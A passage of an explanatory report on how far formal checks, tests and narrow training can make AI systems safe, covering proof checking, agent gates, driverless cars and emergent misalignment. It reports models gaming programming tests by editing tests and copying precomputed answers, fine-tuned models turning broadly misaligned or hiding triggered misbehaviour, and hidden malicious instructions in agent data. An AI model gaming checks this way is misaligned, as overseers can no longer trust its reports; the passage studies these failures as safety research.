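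By mid-2026 this approach had produced only groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The only application that ARIA describes in any detail is the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supply chains work, and identified promising uses for AI. This is a good start on a world model for one domain, but it has not yet produced an AI system with guaranteed behaviour.

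Ammann's best precedent is an older US defence research programme called HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. This shows that proofs can hold up outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the best-known component, the operating system core seL4, is ordinary code that people wrote by hand.

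### Certified safety for agents that use tools

An agent that sends emails and moves money is harder to model than a water tank. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what a gate can guarantee if it inspects each action before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. In Ray's main example, an assistant has to obey three rules:

- Never send any recipient more than a fixed amount in a day.
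- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn access.
- Never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.

A program can enforce the first two rules exactly by keeping running totals and recording when the user withdraws access. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without ever blocking a permitted action only if every violation occurs at a definite step and the gate can detect that step from what has happened so far. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can tell at the time of the payment whether a confirmation will follow.

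The third rule requires someone to judge what counts as personal information. Ray assumes that an AI model does this by scoring each proposed action, and that the gate blocks actions with high scores. The guarantee is then statistical, in that at most a share δ of episodes will be unsafe on average. To achieve this, the developers collect examples of violations and set the blocking threshold so that the gate is expected to miss at most a share δ/H of them, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Over H steps, the risks add up to at most δ. For a task with 20 steps and δ = 5%, the gate may miss only 0.25% of violations.

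The guarantee assumes that the examples and the violations in real use are alike, as if both had been drawn at random from one pool, and that people labelled the examples correctly. It doesn't cover an adversary who changes the model's inputs, unless the developers have proved a limit on how much those changes could raise the miss rate.

The method also needs many examples. With n violations to learn from, it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), even if the model catches them all, so certifying a rate of 0.25% takes at least 399 violations. Ray's test set contained only 35, half of which were available for setting each threshold. That is too few for a 5% limit, so all 23 models Ray tested could meet it only by blocking everything. With a 10% limit, one of them missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. If the shop's gate were that strict, people would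 handle about 780 of its 1,000 daily claims. At three minutes each, this would take 39 hours, compared with 50 if the shop had no agent.

In a separate experiment, Ray put a gate around a working agent. The gate stopped 78% of its actions. The agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%, and it carried out a malicious instruction hidden in its data in 4 of 949 episodes instead of 45. Such results are hard to predict without running the agent, because blocking one action changes what it does next. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, but after a block one may stop while the other tries a different violation.

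*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system with the opposite weakness. Before an agent acts, the proof checker Lean verifies that the action satisfies a set of written conditions. In a test on a small file system, this blocked 67% of unsafe actions and no legitimate ones, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of unsafe actions. The other 33% passed Lean's check because the written conditions were incomplete.

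A narrow domain can reduce both kinds of error. The refund agent has only three possible actions, and the shop can check many of its rules against the till, as with the assistant's first two rules. The shop needs a model's judgement only for the remaining rules.

### Whether the model matches the world

The main objection to all these methods is that they guarantee safety only in a model, which may be wrong. If four disputes are waiting in the morning and five more arrive that day, seven will be waiting the next morning, despite the shield and its proof. Worse, once the environment departs from the model, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops restricting the agent altogether, because it was only required to work in environments that fit the model. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but think it is unavoidable, since nobody can say which actions are safe without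 knowing something about their consequences.

A stronger reply is that people can test a model of a single domain. Suppose the shop has records for 1,300 working days, and new disputes never exceeded the model's daily limit. If the future resembles the past, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about one day in 430 will exceed it. This is useful, but the shield's proof assumes that no day will exceed the limit.

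The shop could be more cautious and assume that three disputes may arrive on any day. But then the procedure marks every state as lost, because two clerks can't keep up with three new disputes a day. A more cautious model is more likely to be true, but it supports fewer guarantees. In this case, the shop at least learns that it needs a third clerk.

The shop can also keep checking the model while the agent runs, which Ammann's plan includes as an extra layer of defence. Suppose four disputes are waiting and three more arrive every day. Even with two clerks, five disputes will be waiting the next morning, then six, then seven. The shop learns on the first day that its model is wrong, and has two more working days to find a third clerk. A car may have less than a second to respond, so formal safety rules for cars have to build in more caution from the start.

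These tests cover only what the model includes. The shop's model includes only the number of disputes, so the tests can't show that one of them is about a heater that burnt a child. A shop can probably list most of what matters in handling refunds, and it has years of records to check the list against. For a general-purpose assistant, the world model would have to include whatever people might do with its answers, and no records would test such a model properly.

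Gumbau Mezquita argues that shields and similar methods permanently sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. A shop that only wants a system to handle refunds loses little by giving up generality.

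## Evidence from mathematics, programming and driving

AI systems already do a lot of work in mathematics, programming and driving, which differ in how much of the desired behaviour people can state and check. Mathematicians can define a correct proof precisely enough for a program to check one. Programmers can state part of what they want as tests. Developers of driverless cars can write a few exact rules, but the cars have to follow them on unpredictable streets.

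### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians skip proof steps that a colleague could fill in, but Lean, the proof checker that Koomullil used to vet an agent's actions, needs every step. A person or an AI model writes commands, other programs expand them into a complete proof, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks that proof against a fixed set of rules.

Suppose someone wants to prove that if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. The complete proof goes like this:

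1. Assume there is a proof of "P and Q".
2. Take the proof of Q out of it, and then the proof of P.
3. Pair them in the opposite order.

The kernel checks that each step follows its rules and that the result matches the statement being proved, even for a proof with a billion steps. A bad proof fails this check even if the programs outside the kernel are full of bugs or the AI model found the proof by guessing.

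A proof can still mislead people in other ways. Its author may have left a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry" or added a convenient axiom, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends a stricter check for both. A trusted person first writes a file containing only the statement to prove. A program called comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches this statement, including every definition it uses, and rechecks the proof with several separately written kernels.

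### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof, which is 13 million lines of Lean code. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The comparator, a checking program, confirmed that this line matched the statement in Mathlib, a library that Lean's users have built and reviewed.

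The agents also wrote and proved 29,511 theorems that the final proof depends on. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. A mistake in one of these statements could waste their time, but it couldn't make the final theorem wrong. If the kernel works, it will reject any proof of a false statement. If a statement is true but differs from what the agents had in mind, the kernel will reject any later step that needs the intended version. So to know what the agents proved, a reader only has to understand one line about whole numbers, because the kernel checks the other 13 million lines.

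Groups describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists these pieces as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published work were small, but 34 needed real attention. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

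A reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what Axiom proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, the author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. If the definition of the largest sporadic group, the Monster, mistakenly described another group, the Monster would be missing from the list, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. The argument is weaker for a mistake that adds something extra to the list, because the claim could still be true.

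### A false proof that passed

The kernel is a program too, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that one part of a certain kind of definition disappeared during processing before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could put an invalid expression there and get the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

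The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) says its author knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. It compares such checkers to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that breaks down when they need it. But the proof passed nanoda by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Two checkers seem safer than one if people keep both up to date.

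Lean now comes with a kernel called con-leche that has a computer-checked proof of consistency. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that this removes programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of false proofs. The guarantee still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the compiler, which turns the kernel's code into a runnable program, works correctly. It also requires some trust in Lean's older kernel, which checked the consistency proof.

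Very few domains have anything like formal proof checking. People can focus almost all their scrutiny on one small program, the proof checker, and improve it for years while the systems that search for proofs change every few months.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

Lean's manual warns that a check can't tell anyone whether a theorem means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and isn't:

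for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists this among the features that have led to mistakes when people translate open problems into Lean.

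Such mistakes are common, even among experts. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand. They reviewed every translation in depth, then used AI models to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, they found that the published theorem itself was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. Nobody has found another mistranslation since the team corrected these errors and published the dataset.

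*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems mistranslate. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations, which shows only that they were grammatical. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 itself and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded how faithful those 198 were. At least one judge rejected 67, and human reviewers agreed with 54 of those rejections.

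Letting the agent see Lean's error messages and revise its work accounted for most of the increase in the share of translations Lean could read, but nearly half of the additional readable translations failed the test of meaning. The agent had a reliable check for grammar but none for meaning, and it sometimes fixed a translation's grammar in a way that damaged its meaning.

| Statements | Translator | Mistranslated |
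|---|---|---|
| Competition problems in a widely used test set | People | About 40% of statements had an error |
| 50 theorems from recent research papers | Experts, after their own review | 22% |
| 227 textbook statements | Agent built on GPT-5.2 | At least 24% |
| The same 227 statements | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1% |

The first row comes from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) and the last two from Zhang and colleagues. The large drop in the last row probably overstates the progress. The reviewers found four errors among 454 translations, but they checked only those that a first judge had rejected, and earlier audits found errors in about 4% of accepted translations. One reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, had written half of the translations.

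Sometimes the formal statement is right but isn't the one people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper has a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily think it did.

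*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in arbitrary mathematical texts is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it in general. It also shows that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof OpenAI wrote for human readers. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it gives no assurance that the written argument is correct.

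Their impossibility theorem is another worst-case result, this one about texts. Mathematicians can explain what they meant, and when Browning and colleagues couldn't tell what a theorem meant, they wrote to its authors. This worked for the 50 papers, though it isn't an algorithm for arbitrary texts.

### Programs that pass their tests

A programmer can test a sorting program by giving it the list 3, 1, 2 and checking that it returns 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also pass. Human programmers rarely write such a program, because they want one that sorts. But an AI model rewarded in training for passing tests may have learnt to do whatever makes the tests pass.

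*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on programming tests. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions, for example by expecting an answer that is off by one. No honest solution can pass such a test, so every pass is cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. Models cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the inputs they expected, and redefining equality between values. Telling GPT-5 firmly to stop and report a contradiction cut its cheating on simpler tasks from more than 90% to about 1%, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated it.

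The experiment is designed to catch cheating, so the 76% doesn't measure how often models cheat on ordinary work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, looked for cheating in tasks that models could do honestly. In June 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and 0.7% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see the whole program that would calculate its score. When asked to make a piece of code run faster, it sometimes found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned a copy.

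These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may cheat less or hide it better. But the experiments show that a partial check can get weaker when somebody relies on it, because a test that is good at catching honest mistakes may be poor at catching a system that is looking for a way to pass. Lean's developers prepare for this by treating AI-written proofs as attacks, which they can do because they only want a valid proof of the right statement. Hiding the tests gives a programmer some of the same protection, but a program can pass hidden tests and still be bad.

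### Tests that reject good programs

Tests also fail in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known measure of how well AI models program. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real problem reported in a public software project. The model has to change the code, and it passes if the project's own tests pass afterwards. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers reviewed each one to remove unfair tasks.

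In February 2026 it recommended that people stop using it. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that o3 couldn't solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the programmer should have been free to choose. One task fails every solution that doesn't contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the instructions never mention.
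- In 18.8%, the tests required extra features. One set of tests covers three separate problems although the instructions describe only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI had picked tasks that a good model often failed, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which alone make up 16% of the whole set.

Some models passed the unfair tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the instructions didn't mention, and the model recalled the name from the project's published release notes. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or instructions from memory. A high score on this benchmark can therefore reflect programming ability, memorized solutions, or both.

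Even when a change to a software project passes the tests, a maintainer reviews it before deciding whether to merge it. In a comparison METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed about 300 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some changes written by people. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and others were badly written.

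Human review adds judgement about qualities that no test yet measures, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code. It takes a skilled person's time, and reviewers differ. Even when the task was as well defined as fixing a reported bug, the software's owners rejected half of the changes that had passed the best available tests.

### Programs with proofs

A programmer can replace tests with a proof that covers every input. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk about the language, describes how a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved the new version correct. The theorem is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any setting, and then decompress it, you get the same data back. No set of tests could establish this, because there are about 10^241 possible files of just 100 bytes.

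However, a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it would lose no data, even though it would save no space. In this case people would notice at once, and the AI-written version also passed zlib's ordinary tests. Using both is sensible because the proof covers every possible file and the tests cover at least some of the qualities that the theorem leaves out. The proof applies to the program as written in Lean, so anyone who runs it has to trust the compiler as well.

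For less familiar programs, errors in the specification are harder to notice. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of formal specifications for programming exercises. In 80 exercises with faults, most of the faults came from pitfalls of the Lean language, but 21 of the specifications were based on a complete misreading of the exercise. Others were too strict, too loose or did not cover an unusual input. The exercises themselves were often ambiguous. One required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether "3-5-2026" is acceptable.

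A programmer can write a date checker for either reading of the specification and prove it correct. If customers type the dates, one of the two programs will reject some of their entries, and the proof doesn't show which reading the shop wanted.

### A rule for following another car

A car's task is easy to describe: take the passengers where they want to go, obey the traffic laws and don't hit anything. No program can check all of that, but engineers have made parts of it exact. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the shortest safe distance to the car in front:

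d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the front car could brake. If d is negative, any distance is safe.

Suppose both cars are driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

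1. Before the rear car starts to brake, it travels 7.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 metres and speeds up to 16.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 16.5²/8 = 34.0 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops within 15²/16 = 14.1 metres.
4. The rear car must therefore stay at least 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres behind.

The formula covers the worst case for both drivers, within stated limits on how quickly they can respond, accelerate and brake. The other rules do the same for cutting in, giving way and driving past places where someone might step out. If all road users followed all the rules and perceived the situation correctly, they would not collide with each other.

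The limits come from knowledge about cars, and real events can exceed them. If the front car hits a fallen tree, it stops almost at once instead of in 14.1 metres, and the rear car, 27.8 metres behind, hits it at about 38 km/h. Engineers could allow for this by setting the gap at 41.9 metres, but other drivers would keep moving into it, and the car would have to drop back each time. A safety rule for a shared road has to make assumptions about what others will do, and more cautious assumptions make the car less useful.

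The formula also takes v_f and the distance as given. Neural networks usually estimate these from the car's cameras and other sensors, and neither the formula nor a shield protects against errors in those estimates. The car can follow the rule and still hit something that its software missed or misclassified as a plastic bag.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and in 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Crashes that set off an airbag or caused serious injuries were also significantly rarer. The cars did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types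 of crash.

The human baseline came from crash records for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. This makes the comparison much fairer than one with a national average, though it still has limits.

- Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo. The crash reports are public, but the company supplied the mileage.
- People don't report all their crashes, so nobody knows the true human rate exactly.
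- Waymo chose the areas and drove mostly on city streets, with almost no motorway journeys. It can also suspend the service in bad conditions, and its staff answer questions from cars that are unsure what to do.
- The study can't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so one would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of average driving. It would take about 230 million miles without any deaths to be 95% confident that the rate is below this average.

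Waymo's safety record shows that a company can make a system based on neural networks much safer than people at driving, a task whose specification is mostly informal. The record reflects the whole operation, including the maps, the remote staff and the decision about where to drive. It doesn't test the Mobileye formula, since Waymo has its own methods.

Some of the remaining failures involve well-known rules. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 occasions in late 2025 when a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus, and the company recalled its software that December. The law is clear and the buses have flashing lights and a stop sign, so the difficulty was getting the cars to recognise the situation and respond to it every time.

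Other failures happen when many cars run into difficulty at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars were designed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but many still sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The staff couldn't keep up, and cars stood still in the road. A procedure for handling unclear cases may work on an ordinary day but fail when many arrive within an hour.

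In the worst known case, a reasonable rule caused harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually right after a minor crash, but whoever designed that response probably didn't consider that a person might be under the car.

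### Structure and the failures that remain

| Domain | What people can check automatically | Where failures remain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Every step of a proof | The statement and its definitions, and rarely the kernel |
| Programs with proofs | A stated property, for every input | Properties that nobody stated, and the compiler |
| Programs with tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs | Untested behaviour, unfair tests, and models that work around the tests |
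| Driving | A few rules, if the car perceives the situation correctly | Perception, unusual situations and other road users |

Mathematics and programming fit the expectation that more structure means fewer failures. False proofs that get past a proof checker's up-to-date kernel are rare enough to make news, while code changes often pass a project's tests and still aren't good enough. As the check gets more complete, more of the remaining failures are errors in the specification. Mathematicians now find mistakes in a fifth of the statements carefully translated into formal language, and almost none in the proofs of those statements.

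Driving fits the pattern less well, because its check is the weakest of the four and Waymo still does far better than the human baseline. This is partly because people count errors differently in each domain. A translated theorem that mishandles zero counts as wrong even if it harms nobody, while a car that misreads the road adds to the injury statistics only if someone is hurt. Nobody has measured all of these domains on one scale, and it's hard to see what the scale would be.

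The effort put into checking also differs. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and for years its cars carried drivers who could take over. Those drivers found problems that nobody had thought to write down. SWE-bench Verified relied on a single review of a fixed set of tasks, and missing an unfair task injured nobody. High stakes justify spending more on checking. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the accident, and the company gave up its taxi service the following year. A shop handling £40 refunds would have neither Waymo's budget nor its reasons to be careful.

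The systems also face different kinds of opposition. A model under pressure to pass a test may look for a way around it, and it may or may not do the same in other tasks. Hardly anyone on the road tries to make a Waymo car crash. Some of the shop's customers are fraudsters, so in this respect refunds are more like software tests than traffic.

People also tend to report on the easiest parts of a domain. Browning and colleagues sorted 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. They translated 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 hardest, because Lean's library still lacks basic notions in areas such as symplectic geometry. By October 2026, other teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 translated theorems. In much of modern mathematics, stating a theorem in Lean may soon be harder for people than proving it is for AI systems.

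## Whether a general model keeps to its domain

A mathematician can use proofs from a general model because Lean rejects the invalid ones. Where there is no such checker, premise 4 requires the system itself to stay in its domain, and that depends partly on how its developers made it narrow. They have three options:

- Build a narrow system. A program that reads 20 yes/no facts and returns one of three decisions can't do anything else.
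- Deploy a general model narrowly, by telling a model trained on much of the internet that it works for a shop and should discuss only refunds.
- Train a general model further on one domain, for instance on the manager's 200,000 past decisions. Developers call this fine-tuning.

An instruction to discuss only refunds adds text to the model's input but doesn't change its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whatever the model learned about poisons or persuasion is still there, and other text may bring it out. Fine-tuning does change the model, but often only slightly. LoRA, a popular method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. For a 5,120 by 5,120 table of weights, the smallest such correction has 10,240 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million in the table. Because the model uses the same weights for many purposes, a correction meant for refunds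 may also change its answers about other things.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code they hadn't asked for, without warning them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, told users to electrocute themselves, and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

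Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the trained domain and that isn't just a loss of ability. If a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, giving more bad medical advice doesn't count. Emergent misalignment also differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an emergently misaligned model can still refuse such requests while giving harmful answers to open-ended questions.

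Betley's team had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. At a rate of 6%, a tester who asked ten questions once each would have about a 54% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

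The team also ran two control experiments, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In one, the model trained on secure answers to the same programming requests. In the other, it trained on the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause broad misalignment, which depended on what the code implied about an assistant that would slip it to an unsuspecting user.

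The result of the second control did not replicate on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B. When Nadaf repeated the comparison, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained on the educational data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

The effect is well established. Other researchers have produced it with bad medical, legal and financial advice, and even with unpopular aesthetic preferences. Domingues and colleagues warn that the reported rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so they built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each resulting model only on items from outside its training domain. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

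For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. This is reassuring for a shop whose records are honest. But if the manager's 200,000 decisions include many in which clerks lied to customers about their legal rights, a model trained on them might behave badly in other domains as well as being dishonest about refunds.

### Why narrow training spreads

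Nadaf contrasts two kinds of explanation for why training a model to produce dangerous code can also make it behave badly elsewhere. In the first, training works like evidence about a character. A model that has learned from human writing has some representation of reckless or malicious people, and someone who secretly hands out dangerous code probably behaves badly in other ways too, so training on the code makes the whole character more likely. In the second, the spread is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour.

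Nadaf had a model read the same answers twice, once after being told the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model's internal activity differed between the two readings in similar ways across four unrelated domains. When Nadaf blocked these patterns of difference during fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random patterns had no effect. When Nadaf added the patterns to a model without the harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

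This supports the first explanation, at least for the one model Nadaf studied. But blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it didn't produce a model that was bad only in the trained domain.

Such a model seems hard to get by ordinary training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for how fast it learned. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite a possible reason from work by Soligo and colleagues, which is that general misalignment takes smaller changes to the weights than misalignment in one domain and is more stable. Domingues and colleagues consider the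 cause still open, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it had trained a model to be fair, honest and open about its own reasoning in areas such as health, law and business. The model did better than one given the same amount of other training on more than 80% of over 50 tests outside the training data. Developers can benefit from this spread, but it is hard to predict. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict how training a model to show more or less of one trait would change its other traits, across 24 traits. The best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, out of a possible 0.85.

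### Ways to keep training narrow

Kaczér and colleagues compared methods that a company could apply while a customer fine-tunes its model. They wanted to prevent broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning the customer's task. One method adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training minimises

task loss + λ · D(new model, original model),

where D measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trouble is that the penalty applies to every change, whether harmful or useful. A model that had to learn an unusual kind of arithmetic did poorly with it.

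Another method is inoculation prompting, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recommends because developers only have to change the prompts. During training, they instruct the model to misbehave, for example by telling it that it is an evil assistant, and they drop the instruction afterwards. The bad answers in the training data are then examples of following an instruction, which should make the model less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

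| Method | Effect on broad misalignment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | Prevents it | Hinders tasks that need very different behaviour |
| Adding an "evil" pattern to the model's activity during training | Prevents it in ordinary fine-tuning | Can stop reinforcement learning from working |
| Inoculation prompting | Prevents it in a large model, less so in a small one | Also weakens the narrow behaviour being taught |
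| Mixing in random good examples | Reduces it | More incoherent answers |
| Mixing in selected good examples | Prevents it | Developers need misaligned models to select them |

The last method did best overall. It selects good answers that are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, and leaves out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent.

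Some of these methods may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when they asked it to format its answers like code.

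The educational control has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data seemed fine without added context, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. Inoculation prompting can also leave triggers for misalignment. A model trained with the instruction to be evil gave misaligned answers when its instructions described it as a direct, honest assistant.

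More training on good examples helps. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the code formatting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training cut misalignment outside the trained domain from 41% to 17%.

A shop that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it on questions that resemble the shop's own claims as well as on general ones, because a model with a hidden fault may pass a general safety test and fail only when the conversation is about parcels.

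### Goals that agree only during training

A system can also leave its domain without any bad examples in its training. In an experiment that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite, developers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent can still get past the obstacles, but it runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

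More levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in all of them. The developers would have had to put the coin in other places. A disadvantage of training within a narrow domain is that the regularities that make the domain easy also make different goals look the same, and nobody finds out which goal the system has learned until a regularity fails.

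### Varied training and reward-seeking

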